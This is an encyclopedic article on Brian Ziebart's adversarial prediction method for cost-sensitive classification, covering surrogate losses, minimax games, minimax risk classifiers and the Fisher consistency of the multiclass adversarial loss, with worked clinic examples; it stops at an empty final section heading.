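# Brian Ziebart's adversarial prediction framework for classification

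## Why classifiers are trained on substitute losses, and Ziebart's alternative

Adversarial prediction is a method for training classifiers, the programs that sort cases into categories. Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC), developed it from about 2014 with Kaiser Asif, Rizal Fathony, Anqi Liu, Xiangli Chen and others. The method treats training as a game between two players. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible answer and tries to minimize the expected loss, a measure of how bad its mistakes are. The adversary chooses which answers count as correct and tries to maximize that loss, but its choices must match certain averages from the training data. This game lets people train a classifier on the loss they care about. Most other methods use a substitute because minimizing that loss directly is often computationally hard.

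### Counting mistakes and pricing them

A clinic that screens patients for pneumonia might describe each patient by features, which are numbers such as temperature, age and blood oxygen. It wants a rule that uses those numbers to assign one of two labels, "pneumonia" or "clear". Its training data are the records of past patients, with their diagnoses.

The simplest way to score a rule is the zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that the average is the error rate. For the clinic this is a poor score, because sending a sick patient home does more harm than ordering a needless X-ray. A cost matrix, a table with a row for each predicted label and a column for each actual one, can hold the difference:

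| | Actually pneumonia | Actually clear |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pneumonia | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted clear | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a missed case has a cost of 10 and a false alarm has a cost of 1. Among a hundred patients, one rule misses 2 cases and raises 3 false alarms, while another misses none and raises 12 false alarms. The first rule has the lower error rate, 5% against 12%, but its total cost is 23, compared with 12 for the second. The zero-one loss is the cost matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Other tasks can use other matrices. If the labels are grades from "poor" to "excellent", for instance, the cost can grow with the distance between the predicted and true grades.

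### Why nobody minimises the error count directly

The obvious way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model parameters that give the smallest average loss on the training examples. Suppose the clinic considers only linear rules, which theorists call halfspaces. Such a rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts pneumonia if the total passes a threshold. If some halfspace separates the sick patients from the healthy ones perfectly, linear programming finds one quickly. Medical records can rarely be separated perfectly, so the clinic usually wants the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes. That one is hard to find because a small change in a weight usually moves no patient across the threshold, so the error count stays flat and then jumps, which gives an algorithm no slope to follow.

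Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994) proved in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* that minimising a halfspace's mistakes is NP-hard, which does not follow from flatness alone. A fast algorithm for it would therefore give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof translates a known hard problem into this one. The known problem is to find the smallest group of people that includes a member of every committee on a list. Each person becomes a positive example and each committee becomes several negative examples, placed so that no halfspace can correctly classify all of a committee's negative examples and all its members' positive examples. Every committee therefore forces at least one mistake, and the fewest possible mistakes equal the size of the smallest group. The same translation rules out a fast algorithm that always comes within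 a fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP.

Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) later proved a stronger hardness result in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. Even when a simple conjunction such as "fever and cough and no vaccination" fits 99% of the examples, finding a halfspace that gets 51% of them right is NP-hard. Always predicting the more common label, without using the features, gets at least 50%.

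These are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about any particular clinic's records. Feldman and colleagues note that halfspaces are efficiently learnable when the label errors are random. The NP-hardness also depends on requiring the answer to be a halfspace. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that no NP-hardness result exists for algorithms that may return any kind of rule, although there is evidence of hardness from cryptographic and average-case assumptions. The theorems do rule out a fast procedure that finds the linear model with the lowest error rate for every data set.

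So practitioners minimise something else. A surrogate loss is a convex function, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, so that an algorithm moving steadily downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. For two labels, write $m$ for the margin: the amount by which the total clears the threshold on the correct side, negative if the prediction is wrong. Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$. Logistic regression minimises the logarithmic loss, $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$. Both lie on or above the zero-one loss everywhere, as a few values show:

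| Margin | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| −10 | 1 | 11 | 14.43 |

The bottom rows show that one patient at margin −10 adds as much hinge loss as ten patients at −0.1, although it is one mistake rather than ten. With this substitute loss, a few outliers can pull the whole boundary towards themselves. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) states that halfspaces found through a convex surrogate are not necessarily optimal.

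Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018) recall in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* that both surrogates are Fisher consistent for two labels. This means that minimising either one on the true distribution, with no limit on the shape of the model, gives the best possible predictions under the zero-one loss. A clinic that fits a linear rule to a few hundred records meets neither condition. With three or more labels, it is also hard to find a hinge loss that is Fisher consistent and works well in practice.

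### Estimating probabilities first

Another common approach leaves the costs out of training. The clinic fits a model that estimates the probability $p$ that a patient has pneumonia, then uses the cost matrix to choose a prediction. Predicting "clear" has an expected cost of $10p$, and predicting "pneumonia" has an expected cost of $1-p$. Predicting "pneumonia" therefore has the lower expected cost whenever $p$ is above 1/11, about 9%. If the probabilities were perfect, no other rule could achieve a lower expected cost.

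The probabilities are never perfect, though, and a large error can do less harm than a small one. If the true probability is 90% and the model puts it at 60%, the clinic still makes the right choice. If the true probability is 12% and the model puts it at 5%, the clinic sends the patient home, at an expected cost of 1.2 compared with 0.88 for an X-ray. Only errors that cross the 9% threshold change the clinic's decision, but a probability model is fitted to get every patient's probability right, using limited data.

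This argument is not conclusive, and the two-step approach is clearly better in one respect. If the price of an X-ray changes, the clinic can adjust its decision threshold without retraining anything.

### Keeping the loss and loosening the data

Surrogate methods keep the training data as they are and approximate the loss. Ziebart's programme, in his own words on UIC's profile page *Brian Ziebart*, is instead "approximating our training data and optimizing over the exact performance measure".

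In the clinic example, the predictor is scored against probabilities of pneumonia chosen by an adversary instead of directly against the recorded diagnoses. The adversary may give each past patient any probability, as long as certain averages match the records, such as the share of patients with pneumonia and the average temperature and age of those who had it. These requirements are called feature constraints. The predictor then chooses the probabilities that minimize the expected cost against the worst choice these constraints allow. Because both players choose probabilities instead of fixed labels, the expected cost varies smoothly with each player's choice instead of jumping, so the exact cost matrix can stay in the problem.

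The hardness theorems still hold, because the clinic is now solving a different problem. The predictor that does best in the game has the lowest worst-case cost over every answer key that fits the averages, but it may not make the fewest mistakes on the recorded diagnoses. This difference matters less when the features impose many constraints, because the adversary's answers then stay close to the real ones. With few constraints, the adversary has more freedom and the predictor has to be cautious. Fathony and colleagues also show that the game is still equivalent to minimising a convex surrogate, though one derived from the cost matrix rather than chosen by a designer.

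### Earlier games against nature

Statisticians had used such games for decades. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to statistical decisions. The statistician picks a decision rule, nature picks the distribution behind the data, and a minimax rule makes the worst-case expected loss as small as possible. Wald dropped an earlier assumption that losses vary continuously, partly to cover losses that can only be 0 or 1.

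In *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, Topsøe (1979) restricted nature in a way much more like Ziebart's restriction on the adversary. An observer chooses a code for reporting a system's outcomes, and nature chooses a distribution from a set consistent with what the observer knows. The observer's loss is the average message length. The best code uses about $-\log_2 q$ binary digits for an outcome of probability $q$, so the loss is logarithmic. Topsøe proved that, if the set is convex and its entropies are bounded, the value of this game equals the largest entropy in the set. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and choosing the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts was already a popular principle with a disputed rationale. Topsøe's result supported the principle by showing that a code based on this distribution minimizes the worst-case average message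 length.

For example, suppose the clinic grades pneumonia as 0 (none), 1 (mild) or 2 (severe) and knows only that the average grade is 0.5. The maximum entropy distribution gives the three grades probabilities of about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, and forecasting these probabilities gives logarithmic losses of 0.70, 1.90 and 3.11. The losses rise in equal steps, so the expected loss depends only on the average grade. It is 1.30 for every distribution that averages 0.5, such as half none and half mild, or three quarters none and one quarter severe, so an adversary can't raise it by switching between them. Any other forecast would have a higher expected loss if the maximum entropy distribution were the truth.

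Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended this to any loss function, under some regularity conditions. They define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the distribution can achieve. For the logarithmic loss, this is the ordinary entropy. For the zero-one loss, it is 1 minus the probability of the most likely outcome, which changes the solution to the clinic example. Nature now does best with half the patients at grade 0 and half at grade 1, and a clinic that always predicts grade 0 has an error rate of at most 50%.

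Grünwald and Dawid took a neutral stance on whether anyone should use minimax methods, and warned that such methods have problems of their own. A proof that a rule is best against the worst case does not show that the worst case is the one to plan for. Ziebart's programme uses the same mathematics, so the question of whether to plan for the worst case applies to it too.

It is also linked to the logarithmic game through Ziebart's earlier work. He became known for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to taxi drivers' routes. Among the distributions over routes that matched the drivers' observed totals, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of turns, it chose the most uncertain one. On 7,403 withheld trips around Pittsburgh,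 the method's most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for a rival margin-based method. Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, justified a later version of the approach by its worst-case logarithmic loss and cited Grünwald and Dawid for the point.

Classification fits the same pattern. When the game is to predict a patient's label from their features under logarithmic loss, the maximum entropy solution is logistic regression. Adversarial prediction keeps the constraints but replaces the logarithmic loss with the user's own cost matrix.

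### Other adversaries in machine learning

The word "adversarial" more often refers to an attacker who alters the input, for instance by changing an image's pixels slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* combines such an attacker with a cost matrix, which specifies how harmful each switch from one label to another is. Ziebart's adversary changes only the diagnosis used for scoring, not the patient's temperature or age, so the game does not protect a classifier against altered inputs.

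Ziebart's method also differs from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. Ziebart's method generates no new data and needs no second network. Its adversary is a mathematical way to represent how much uncertainty about the labels remains when only a set of averages is known.

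### The people and the papers

Ziebart earned his doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and is now a professor of computer science at UIC. Asif, Wei Xing, Sima Behpour and Ziebart presented the game for arbitrary cost matrices in *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification*, at the 2015 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Later conference papers derived the surrogate losses that the game yields for ordinary multiclass error (2016) and for graded labels (2017), and proved Fisher consistency for symmetric losses (2018). Fathony and colleagues, including Liu, Mohammad Ali Bashiri and Xinhua Zhang, combined these results in a long 2018 article, which also extended the consistency proof to non-symmetric losses and added classifiers that may decline to answer.

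According to the UIC profile, the programme extends beyond cost matrices to training data that differ systematically from the cases met in use, performance measures that score a whole set of predictions at once, and structured predictions such as sequences and trees. The US National Science Foundation funded several of these projects. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded one titled "Towards Safer Inductive Learning", which reflects Ziebart's view that predictors trained this way are safer.

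## The game for arbitrary costs of error

The game that Asif and colleagues presented in 2015 works with any cost matrix and any number of labels. Write $C(\hat y,\check y)$ for the cost of predicting $\hat y$ when the adversary's label is $\check y$. For each input $x$ in the training data, the predictor chooses label probabilities $\hat P(\hat y\mid x)$ and the adversary chooses label probabilities $\check P(\check y\mid x)$. The predictor's problem is

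$$\min_{\hat P}\ \max_{\check P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[C(\hat Y,\check Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X,\check Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X,Y)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the recorded label and each expectation averages over the training inputs. The function $\phi(x,y)$ turns an input and a label into a list of numbers. Usually the list has one block per label: the patient's measurements go into the block for label $y$, and zeros fill the rest. The constraint then applies to each label's totals separately.

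### From one large game to many small ones

The constraint links all the patients, because the adversary can call one patient sicker only if it compensates for this in other patients. Asif and colleagues removed this link in a few steps, and Fathony and colleagues later explained why each step is valid.

They begin by swapping the minimum and the maximum, so that the adversary moves first. The expected cost is linear in each player's probabilities, and each player chooses from a bounded convex set, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the value stays the same. Next they replace the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\theta$, one for each entry of $\phi$. These act as prices: the adversary now collects $\theta\cdot(\phi(x,\check y)-\phi(x,y))$ on top of the cost, and an inner minimisation over $\theta$ makes any departure from the recorded averages ruinous. A second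 swap, which Sion's more general minimax theorem permits, moves $\theta$ to the outside. Once $\theta$ is fixed, nothing connects one patient to another, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\check P}\ \min_{\hat P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[C(\hat Y,\check Y)+\theta\cdot(\phi(x_i,\check Y)-\phi(x_i,y_i))\big].$$

Each term of the sum is a separate game for one training example. Let $f_j=\theta\cdot\phi(x,j)$ be the potential of label $j$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities. The payoff is $p^{\mathsf T}Cq+f\cdot q-f_y$, so the adversary adds $f_j$ to the payoff by choosing label $j$. Neither player can change the last term, $f_y$, so the method also works for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. The clinic computes the potentials, solves the game without $f_y$ and uses the predictor's probabilities.

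A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, solves each game:

$$\max_{q,\,v}\ v+f\cdot q-f_y\quad\text{subject to}\quad (Cq)_i\ge v\ \text{for every } i,\quad q_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j q_j=1.$$

Here $(Cq)_i$ is the expected cost of predicting label $i$ against the adversary's mixture. The constraints keep $v$ at or below the smallest of these expected costs, and maximising $v$ makes it equal to that minimum. With $k$ labels the program has only $k+1$ unknowns. The solution to the dual program, which standard solvers also return, gives the predictor's probabilities.

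### Two labels with unequal costs

Suppose the clinic prices a missed pneumonia at 3 and a false alarm at 1. With "pneumonia" as label 1 and "clear" as label 2, the cost matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the difference between the potentials matters, so let them be $(0,\psi)$. A positive $\psi$ means that the patient's measurements point towards "clear".

If the adversary gives pneumonia probability $q$, predicting "pneumonia" has an expected cost of $1-q$ and predicting "clear" has an expected cost of $3q$. The two are equal at $q=1/4$, where each is 0.75. As $q$ rises, the adversary gains $3-\psi$ per unit below that point and loses $1+\psi$ per unit above it. So the adversary plays $(1/4,3/4)$ for every $\psi$ strictly between $-1$ and $3$.

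The predictor, in turn, makes the adversary indifferent. If it predicts "pneumonia" with probability $p$, the adversary collects $3(1-p)$ by choosing "pneumonia" and $p+\psi$ by choosing "clear". The two payoffs are equal when $p=(3-\psi)/4$.

The adversary's 1/4 is the decision threshold for these costs. A clinic that knew the true probabilities would predict pneumonia for anyone above 25%. The adversary chooses the probability that is least useful for the clinic to know. The predictor's probability is a hedge, not an estimate of how likely the disease is. At $\psi=0$, the predictor chooses pneumonia three times out of four because a missed case costs three times as much as a false alarm. As $\psi$ rises towards 3, that probability falls steadily to zero.

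Outside this range, neither player mixes. Both choose "pneumonia" when $\psi\le-1$ and "clear" when $\psi>3$. When $\psi=3$, the predictor chooses "clear" and the adversary is indifferent between several mixtures.

### Training

Training finds the $\theta$ that minimises the average value of the small games. For any fixed choice of the adversary's probabilities, the predictor's best reply does not depend on $\theta$, so the payoff is a linear function of $\theta$. Each game's value is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes both it and the average convex in $\theta$. This holds for any cost matrix, so even an irregular one cannot create local minima that are not global.

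The upper edge has kinks, where no single slope exists, so the algorithm uses a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the curve at that point. The subgradient here is the adversary's expected features minus the observed ones:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_j q_j^{(i)}\,\phi(x_i,j)-\phi(x_i,y_i)\Big),$$

where $q^{(i)}$ is the adversary's solution for example $i$. Each round of training computes the potentials, solves every game, forms this difference and moves $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction. Training has converged when the adversary, playing its best, reproduces the recorded averages.

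As a small example of the whole loop, suppose the clinic has recorded only the diagnoses of 100 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia. The only feature is 1 for "clear" and 0 for "pneumonia", so $\psi$ itself is the single parameter. The feature's observed average is 0.9.

| $\psi$ | Adversary's probability of pneumonia | Predictor's probability of pneumonia | Average game value |
|---|---|---|---|
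| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | anything from 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

At $\psi=0$, the adversary labels 75% of patients clear, compared with 90% in the records. The subgradient is −0.15, so training raises $\psi$. Above $\psi=3$, the adversary labels everyone clear, the subgradient becomes +0.10, and training lowers $\psi$. $\psi$ settles at 3, where the adversary can match the records by assigning pneumonia a probability of 0.10. The predictor then predicts "clear" for everyone, at an expected cost of 0.30 per patient, compared with 0.90 for treating everyone as sick. This is the right choice for a clinic that knows only the overall pneumonia rate, because 10% is below the 25% threshold.

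Asif and colleagues show that when a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly, the method is equivalent to a hard-margin support vector machine, which chooses the separating boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. In the two-label game, a pneumonia patient adds nothing to the training objective once $\psi\le-1$, and a clear patient adds nothing once $\psi\ge3$. Many parameter vectors bring the total to zero on separable data. Of these, the one with the smallest weights, leaving the constant term aside, has the widest gap, because $\psi$ can go from −1 to 3 with a gentler slope when the gap is wider. The predictor's probability passes one half at $\psi=1$, in the middle of the gap. Other pairs of costs also put this crossing in the middle, so the costs affect the boundary only when some training mistakes are unavoidable.

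### What the bound on expected cost requires

Asif and colleagues report that the method helps on cost-sensitive classification tasks. At equilibrium, no labelling that satisfies the feature constraints can raise the predictor's expected cost above the value of the game, which training computes as a by-product. So if the true label probabilities satisfy the constraints, the true expected cost can't exceed that value.

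The game's value is a maximum on the expected cost only if the true averages match the constraints. The constraints use averages from a finite sample, which almost always differ a little from the true ones. In the example with 100 patients, the game's value is 0.30. If the true rate of pneumonia were 13%, a sample of 100 could easily contain only 10 cases, since the count has a standard deviation of about 3.4. Labeling every patient "clear" would then have an expected cost of 0.39 per patient, 30% more than the supposed maximum.

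Asif and colleagues respond by adding slack to the constraints, so that the adversary only has to come close to the measured averages. In the minimisation over $\theta$, this adds a penalty on the size of the parameters, which is the same regularisation that most learning methods use. With a slack of 5 percentage points, the adversary can raise the rate of pneumonia to 15%, and the value of the game rises to 0.45, which is above the 0.39. The guarantee holds if the slack is large enough, but the user has to choose how much to allow, and more slack makes the guarantee weaker.

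A second gap in the guarantee is that the bound covers only the predictor's mixed strategy, so it may not hold if the clinic wants a definite answer and rounds that strategy to its most probable label. At $\psi=0$ in the two-label game, the expected cost of the mixed strategy is 0.75 whichever label is correct. The rounded rule always predicts "pneumonia", so the cost is 0 for a sick patient and 1 for a healthy one, and an adversary could raise the expected cost above 0.75. Rounding can multiply the expected cost by at most $k$, because the most probable of $k$ labels has a probability of at least $1/k$, but even a factor of two is large for a guarantee.

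### Minimax risk classifiers

Santiago Mazuelas, of the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics in Bilbao, and several co-authors have worked on closing the first gap. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, credit Asif and colleagues' paper among their inspirations but object that the 2015 game fixes the inputs to those in the training data. New patients will have measurements that no training patient had, so the true distribution of patients and diagnoses is never among the adversary's options, however much slack the feature constraints have. The game's bound therefore applies to the training patients, with their diagnoses drawn afresh, but not to new patients. Mazuelas and his co-authors think such methods generalise to new cases only as well as other forms of empirical risk minimisation do.

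A minimax risk classifier lets the adversary choose the inputs as well as the labels. The adversary may pick any joint distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[\phi(X,Y)]-\tau\big|\le\lambda$$

in every entry, where $\tau$ holds the training averages and $\lambda$ holds the slack for each one. Instead of averaging the small games over the training patients, the training problem now takes the worst one over all possible inputs. In return, the true distribution can be inside the set, and statistics can say how likely that is. For $m$ measurements between −1 and 1 and $k$ labels, Mazuelas and colleagues show that a slack of

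$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2mk/\delta)}{n}}$$

on every average is enough with probability at least $1-\delta$. When that happens, the game's value is a true upper bound on the error rate for new cases.

This slack is large. With 10 measurements, two labels, 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, it is about 0.12, so the adversary could raise a 10% rate of pneumonia to 22%. Reducing the slack to 0.012 would take 100,000 patients. Mazuelas and colleagues acknowledge that slack of this size is often too large for good learning, and they recommend training with a smaller value and using the larger one to calculate the guarantee separately. They also prove that if an average is off by more than its slack, the error rate can exceed the game's value by at most the excess times the size of the corresponding parameter, added up over the averages.

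In their main comparison, on ten common datasets, they set the slack to 0.3 standard errors. An interval that narrow contains the true value of a single average only about a quarter of the time, and the classifiers used hundreds of averages at once, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The game's value was still a useful estimate, typically within about 5 percentage points of the measured error rate, or 10 points after rounding. Rounding can in theory double the error rate, but it lowered the rate on nine of the ten datasets and left it unchanged on the tenth. On the QSAR data, about chemical compounds, the error fell from 18% to 12%. The rounded classifiers came within about one percentage point of a tuned support vector machine on all ten datasets. Rounding therefore seems sensible in practice, although these tests used the zero-one loss rather than unequal costs.

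Training is slow because the objective is a worst case over all inputs, and the usual method of learning from a few examples at a time requires an average over examples. With $k$ labels, the linear program has $2^k-1$ constraints for every training example, or 1,023 for ten labels. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, start with a few constraints and repeatedly add the ones that the current solution violates most, which they find by sorting the labels by potential. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, this cut the training time from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. Training on a dataset with 100 labels, which the earlier method could not finish, took 27 hours.

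*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) applies the same game to boosting, which combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, and uses the rules' predictions as the features. The paper's guarantees allow for wrong training labels, including deliberately altered ones. On eight datasets with clean labels, the game's value was again close to the measured error, but on three of them it was slightly too low. On records of the Titanic's passengers, for instance, the value was 20% and the measured error was 22%. With 10% of the training labels flipped at random, the value was above the measured error on all eight datasets. In practice, the value has therefore worked better as an estimate of the error rate than as an upper bound on it.

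The most recent extension involves Anqi Liu, a collaborator of Ziebart's now at Johns Hopkins University. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) play the game with a family of losses that runs from the zero-one loss to the logarithmic loss, and use it to train deep neural networks. They fix the input distribution to the true one, so the true distribution can still satisfy the constraints and the problem becomes an average again, which ordinary training methods can handle.

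Their results include a direct test of the pure zero-one game on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories:

| Training loss | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 20% of labels wrong | Accuracy, 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 64.7% | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Zero-one game | 62.2% | 57.6% | 42.0% |
| Intermediate game | 64.4% | 58.9% | 52.7% |

The zero-one game lost some accuracy on clean labels, gained five points with moderate noise and lost that advantage with heavy noise. The intermediate game was nearly as good as the logarithmic loss on clean labels and clearly better on noisy ones. The zero-one game's probabilities were also poor forecasts, with calibration errors (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) of 60% to 76% on clean data across four image datasets. That fits the two-label example, where the predictor chooses probabilities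 to hedge against the adversary, not to estimate the chance of disease. As in the 2022 experiments, Bondugula and colleagues chose the slack for accuracy, and their setting of $10^{-5}$ is far below the value required for the error bound.

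## The loss function for multiclass error and its consistency

The 2015 method solves a linear program for every training example at every step, which is slow. For the zero-one loss, Fathony, Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2016), replaced the program with a formula. If $y$ is the true label and $f$ holds the potentials of the $k$ labels, the value of the game for one example is

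$$\mathrm{AL}(f,y)=\max_{S\neq\emptyset}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\Big(|S|-1+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\Big)-f_y,$$

where $S$ runs over all non-empty sets of labels and $|S|$ is the number of labels in the set. This is the adversarial surrogate loss for ordinary error.

### Where the formula comes from

The adversary uses only the labels in the set $S$, each with probability $1/|S|$. The predictor's best reply is to name the adversary's most probable label, which makes the expected loss 1 minus the largest of the adversary's probabilities. The adversary therefore maximises $1-\max_j q_j+f\cdot q$. If it caps every probability at some level, it does best by filling the labels with the highest potentials up to the cap and putting the remainder on the next label. As the cap moves from $1/3$ to $1/2$, the objective changes linearly, so it is highest at one of the two ends, where three or two labels share the probability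 equally. The same holds between $1/(k+1)$ and $1/k$ for every positive integer $k$, so an even spread over some set of labels is optimal.

Fathony and colleagues (2018) prove this from the geometry of the linear program, which always has a solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. At a corner, each label either has probability zero or has an expected loss of $v$ when predicted, but never both. Predicting label $i$ has an expected loss of $1-q_i$, so every label with a positive probability has probability $1-v$.

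Ten labels have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but an algorithm needs to look at only ten of them. It sorts the labels by potential and adds them to $S$ one at a time, starting with the highest. Adding a label raises the value exactly when its potential plus 1 is greater than the current value. Once a label fails this test, all later ones fail too, because their potentials are no higher. Sorting takes $O(k\log k)$ time, which grows only a little faster than the number of labels. The best general bound that Fathony and colleagues give for the linear program grows as $k^{3.5}$.

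Suppose the clinic now uses three labels, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and clear, and counts every mistake equally. A patient with bacterial pneumonia, label 1, has potentials $f=(1.0,\,0.6,\,-0.5)$. The first label alone gives a value of 1.0. The second label passes the test, since $0.6+1>1.0$, and raises the value to $(1.0+0.6+1)/2=1.3$. The third label fails, since $-0.5+1<1.3$. So $S=\{1,2\}$, the adversary plays $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and the loss is $1.3-1.0=0.3$.

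The predictor gives label $j$ the probability $\max(0,\,f_j+1-1.3)$, so the probabilities are $(0.7,\,0.3,\,0)$. The adversary then gets 1.3 from either of the first two labels and only 0.5 from the third, so it gains nothing by deviating.

The loss of 0.3 is also the predictor's chance of choosing a wrong label. The two are equal whenever the true label is in $S$. If the true label is outside $S$, the predictor is always wrong and the loss is at least 1. Minimising this loss therefore minimises an upper bound on the randomised predictor's error rate, and the bound is exact for many examples.

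### Three older hinge losses

Researchers had already extended the support vector machine's hinge loss to three or more labels in several ways. Fathony and colleagues compare their loss with the three best-known versions, each named after its inventors. With $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, they are

$$\text{Crammer–Singer: }\max_{j\ne y}\,[1+f_j-f_y]_+\qquad \text{Weston–Watkins: }\sum_{j\ne y}[1+f_j-f_y]_+$$

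$$\text{Lee–Lin–Wahba: }\sum_{j\ne y}[1+f_j]_+\ \text{ with }\ \sum_j f_j=0.$$

Crammer–Singer penalizes only the wrong label with the highest potential, while Weston–Watkins sums the penalties for all wrong labels whose potentials are not far enough below the true label's. In *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) describe both as using relative margins, since they depend only on differences between potentials. Lee–Lin–Wahba uses absolute margins, requiring each wrong label's potential to be below −1 regardless of the true label's potential. The adversarial loss uses relative margins.

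For the patient above, the four losses depend on the true label as follows. The Lee–Lin–Wahba values use the same potentials, shifted to sum to zero.

| Loss | True label 1 | True label 2 | True label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| Crammer–Singer | 0.60 | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| Weston–Watkins | 0.60 | 1.40 | 4.60 |
| Lee–Lin–Wahba | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.87 |

### Fisher consistency

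Fisher consistency concerns training on the true distribution with unrestricted potentials. Because the potentials can take any values for each combination of measurements, we only need to consider one group of patients with identical measurements. Suppose their true label probabilities are $d=(0.40,\,0.35,\,0.25)$. The best prediction is label 1, with an error rate of 0.60.

The proof needs two steps. First, the adversary could always choose $d$ itself, so the expected adversarial loss is at least

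$$\Big(1-\max_j d_j+f\cdot d\Big)-f\cdot d=1-\max_j d_j=0.60,$$

whatever the potentials are. The potentials $(2/3,\,-1/3,\,-1/3)$ reach this minimum: the value of the game before subtracting $f_y$ is 2/3, the average of $f_y$ is 1/15, and the difference is 0.60.

Second, any other minimiser must also give label 1 the highest potential. If the expected loss is 0.60, then $d$ is one of the adversary's best choices, so moving a little probability from one label to another can't raise the adversary's payoff. Near $d$, that payoff is $1-q_1+f\cdot q$, so it must stay constant, which requires $f_1-1=f_2=f_3$. Label 1's potential is therefore exactly 1 higher than the others. The argument works for any number of labels. The 2018 article also covers ties for the most probable label and extends the proof to other losses.

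The older losses have different minimisers for the same patients:

| Loss | Minimising potentials | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | Label 1 |
| Crammer–Singer | (0, 0, 0) | Three-way tie |
| Weston–Watkins | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) | Tie between labels 1 and 2 |
| Lee–Lin–Wahba | (2, −1, −1) | Label 1 |

The Crammer–Singer loss averages 1 when the three potentials are tied. If label 1's potential rises above the other two by $t$, up to 1, the loss falls by $t$ for 40% of the patients and rises by $t$ for the other 60%, so the average increases. If a label has a probability above one half, raising its potential in this way lowers the average. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, credit Liu with showing that Crammer–Singer is consistent only under this kind of condition. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support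 Vector Machines*, also proposed repairing inconsistent losses by either bounding the potentials or capping the hinge.

Weston–Watkins does separate label 3 from the others, because it is consistent for a different task. *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (Wang and Scott, 2020) links it to a loss for ranking groups of labels. Under that loss, as *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) explains, the answer is a nested sequence of sets, and the penalty grows with the size of the sets needed to reach the true label. For these patients, the best answer is "1 or 2, then 3".

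The adversarial loss does not strictly generalise the support vector machine. With two labels and a margin $m$, it becomes $\max(0,\,(1-m)/2,\,-m)$, which has kinks at 1 and −1, while the hinge loss has only the one at 1. At a margin of −0.1 it is 0.55, which is below the zero-one loss of 1, whereas the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues constructed another loss that reduces to the hinge loss for two labels, up to a constant factor, and is still consistent for zero-one error. They consider some of the flat faces of the adversarial loss generally unnecessary for consistency.

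### From perfect data to real data

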